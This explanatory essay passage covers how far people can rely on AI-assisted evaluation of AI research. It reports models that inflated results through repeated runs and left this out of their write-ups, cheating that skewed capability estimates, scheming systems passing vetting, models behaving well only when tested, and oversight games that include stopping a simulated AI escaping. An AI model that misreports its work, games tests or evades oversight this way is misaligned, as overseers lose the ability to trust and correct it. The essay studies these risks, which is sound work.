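Another 20 checks with the same blind spot would leave the risk at 10%. A single check that lacked the blind spot but missed half of all faults would cut it to 5%.

Comparing checks two at a time can miss a dependence among them. Suppose checks A and B each miss half of all faults, independently, and check C misses a fault exactly when A and B both catch it or both miss it. Any two of the three look independent, but all three miss the same 25% of faults, rather than the 12.5% expected if they were fully independent.

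Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents, to biases that human reviewers have in common, and to assumptions built into the research itself. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a system is safe but all assume the same theory of how models behave. A laboratory that counted them as ten independent findings would be overconfident, even if each paper's uncertainty estimate was correct. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing debate protocols can prevent this overconfidence, because those protocols recombine the parts of a claim in simple ways, while a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

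They do not measure how strongly any real checks are correlated. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike describes a method that could help measure this. Researchers plant a flaw in a real answer and show each evaluator, at random, either the original or the flawed version. Leike wanted to find out whether AI assistants help people spot flaws, but a laboratory could also run all its checks on the same planted flaws and count how often several checks miss the same flaw. This would not reveal a blind spot that the checks share with the people planting the flaws.

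### How well people and AI systems judge AI research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two fuzzy research questions, each the central question of an unpublished paper. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and were therefore unusually well qualified to judge, graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

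The agents did the engineering with almost no help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

Each agent could also consult an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Over 15 rounds of revision, it never accepted a draft. It raised many of the objections the authors later raised, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A more lenient AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the strict reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026),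 AI reviewers rated agent-written papers favourable or borderline for a workshop, but those ratings were not calibrated against human decisions.

Human reviewers are inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees for the NeurIPS conference judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors knew their subject far better than most reviewers do, but they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was small, at two papers, though repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

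The research group Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method, giving each model 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was to match the gain from a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of that gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

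Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described old ideas as if they were new.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. Epoch AI's agents had a metric to improve, which may explain the difference, but two small studies are not enough to tell. Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. The evaluator METR (2026) reported that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

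People caught the problems in both studies, but the authors had spent months on the same questions, and Epoch AI had transcripts and a human result for comparison. A laboratory reading a new kind of safety argument might have no such result to check it against.

### Each generation vetting the next

Some researchers hope to vet very capable systems through a chain of overseers. People first establish that one system is trustworthy. That system helps them vet a slightly more capable one, which helps them vet the next, and so on. If each gap in capability is small, each system should be able to do the work of vetting the next.

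However, every link has to hold. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that seven links all hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. One failure can also lead to others, because a scheming system that passes vetting will help vet its successor.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on such chains. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent. They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about 9% of the time. They then estimated how skill rises with general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. From these estimates they calculated how often the best possible chain would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

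| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

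Extra links help only if the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. In the simplest version of the model, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. Let g be the total gap in general ability, a the overseer's advantage between equals, and n the number of equal steps. The chain succeeds with probability

[1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

For a gap of 500 points, this gives:

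| Overseer's advantage between equals | One step | More steps |
|---|---|---|
| 500 points | 50% | 66% with three, the best number |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% with two, the best number |
| −100 points | 3% | 1% with two |

Smaller steps make each link stronger but add more links, so a chain cannot rescue a form of oversight that favours the opponent.

The games are too crude for their percentages to be good predictions for a real laboratory. The researchers prompted models to act as adversaries instead of training them to, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. Still, Engels and colleagues note that American rules require aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per flight hour, and even the best chain in these tables is far less reliable than that.

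The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. It warns that people may struggle to verify this oversight.

### The case for automating the work anyway

Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people do not have to solve alignment once and for all. They only need to build a system that does useful alignment research and then evaluate its work, which Leike claims is a lot easier than doing the research themselves. Wentworth's example of the flawed fridge is a reason to doubt that evaluation is easier in general.

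In the talk, Leike divides recursive reward modelling into levels. People judge level-one tasks without help, level-two tasks with an assistant trained on level one, and so on. If all alignment research could be done at level two, it would contain no flaw that people could confirm once it was pointed out. Leike thinks level two would help a great deal, but concedes that at higher levels it becomes very hard to know when to trust the assistant. A model might be better than its supervisors at detecting when a task was beyond them, and could then act without constraint. Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* lists worrying behaviour in several models, but still says the problem increasingly looks solvable.

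The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also thinks there is a real chance of success, with many ways to fail. Carlsmith would first do a great deal of research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then use the results to help automate conceptual work, which is harder to check. In a later comment, Carlsmith granted that the difficulty of evaluation is a reason to expect alignment to be harder to automate than other fields.

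Some evidence supports starting with experiments. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, AI agents improved models' scores on safety benchmarks without reducing their capability. The best method beat ideas from experienced researchers, and it held up in a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger. But a model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass both the benchmarks and the audit.

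Bowkis and colleagues, like Leike, want agents that can do this research reliably. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people would notice when the work had become too hard for them to evaluate even with help.

### How much reliance the evidence supports

Most people who consider a learned solution face smaller risks than an AI laboratory does. The reliance they can justify depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether they could undo it, and what kind of check they have. As a rough guide:

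| Stakes | Can people undo a mistake? | Type of check | Reliance justified | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Either | Proof or certificate for a statement that people understand | Full reliance on what the statement covers, whatever its source | Exam timetable with no clashes |
| Low | Either | Quick measured outcome | Free use, with continued measurement | Protein designs for a laboratory to test |
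| Low | Either | A judge's opinion | Use as a draft, with a random sample checked | Council newsletter |
| High | Yes | Measured outcomes on similar cases | Use in stages, with someone able to stop it | Hospital letters about follow-up scans |
| High | Yes | AI-assisted judges who have caught planted errors | Advice to a qualified person, who decides | Changes to a bank's login software |
| High | No | Tests and measured outcomes on similar cases | Use only within tested conditions, with a backup that works without the system | Running a nuclear reactor |
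| High | No | Judges, audits and inspections that may share a blind spot | None on their own: they can justify stopping but not going ahead | Releasing an AI system more capable than its overseers |

The flood barrier starts in the bottom row because people could drown if it failed and the council's evidence is mostly opinion. The council can get better evidence before it votes. Engineers could recheck every step of the strength calculations, where one wrong figure could be fatal. The council could also put up temporary barriers for a few winters and compare the river's actual levels with the report's predictions. If it can afford neither, it can still use the report to look for weaknesses in the engineers' smaller plan, and build the smaller plan instead.
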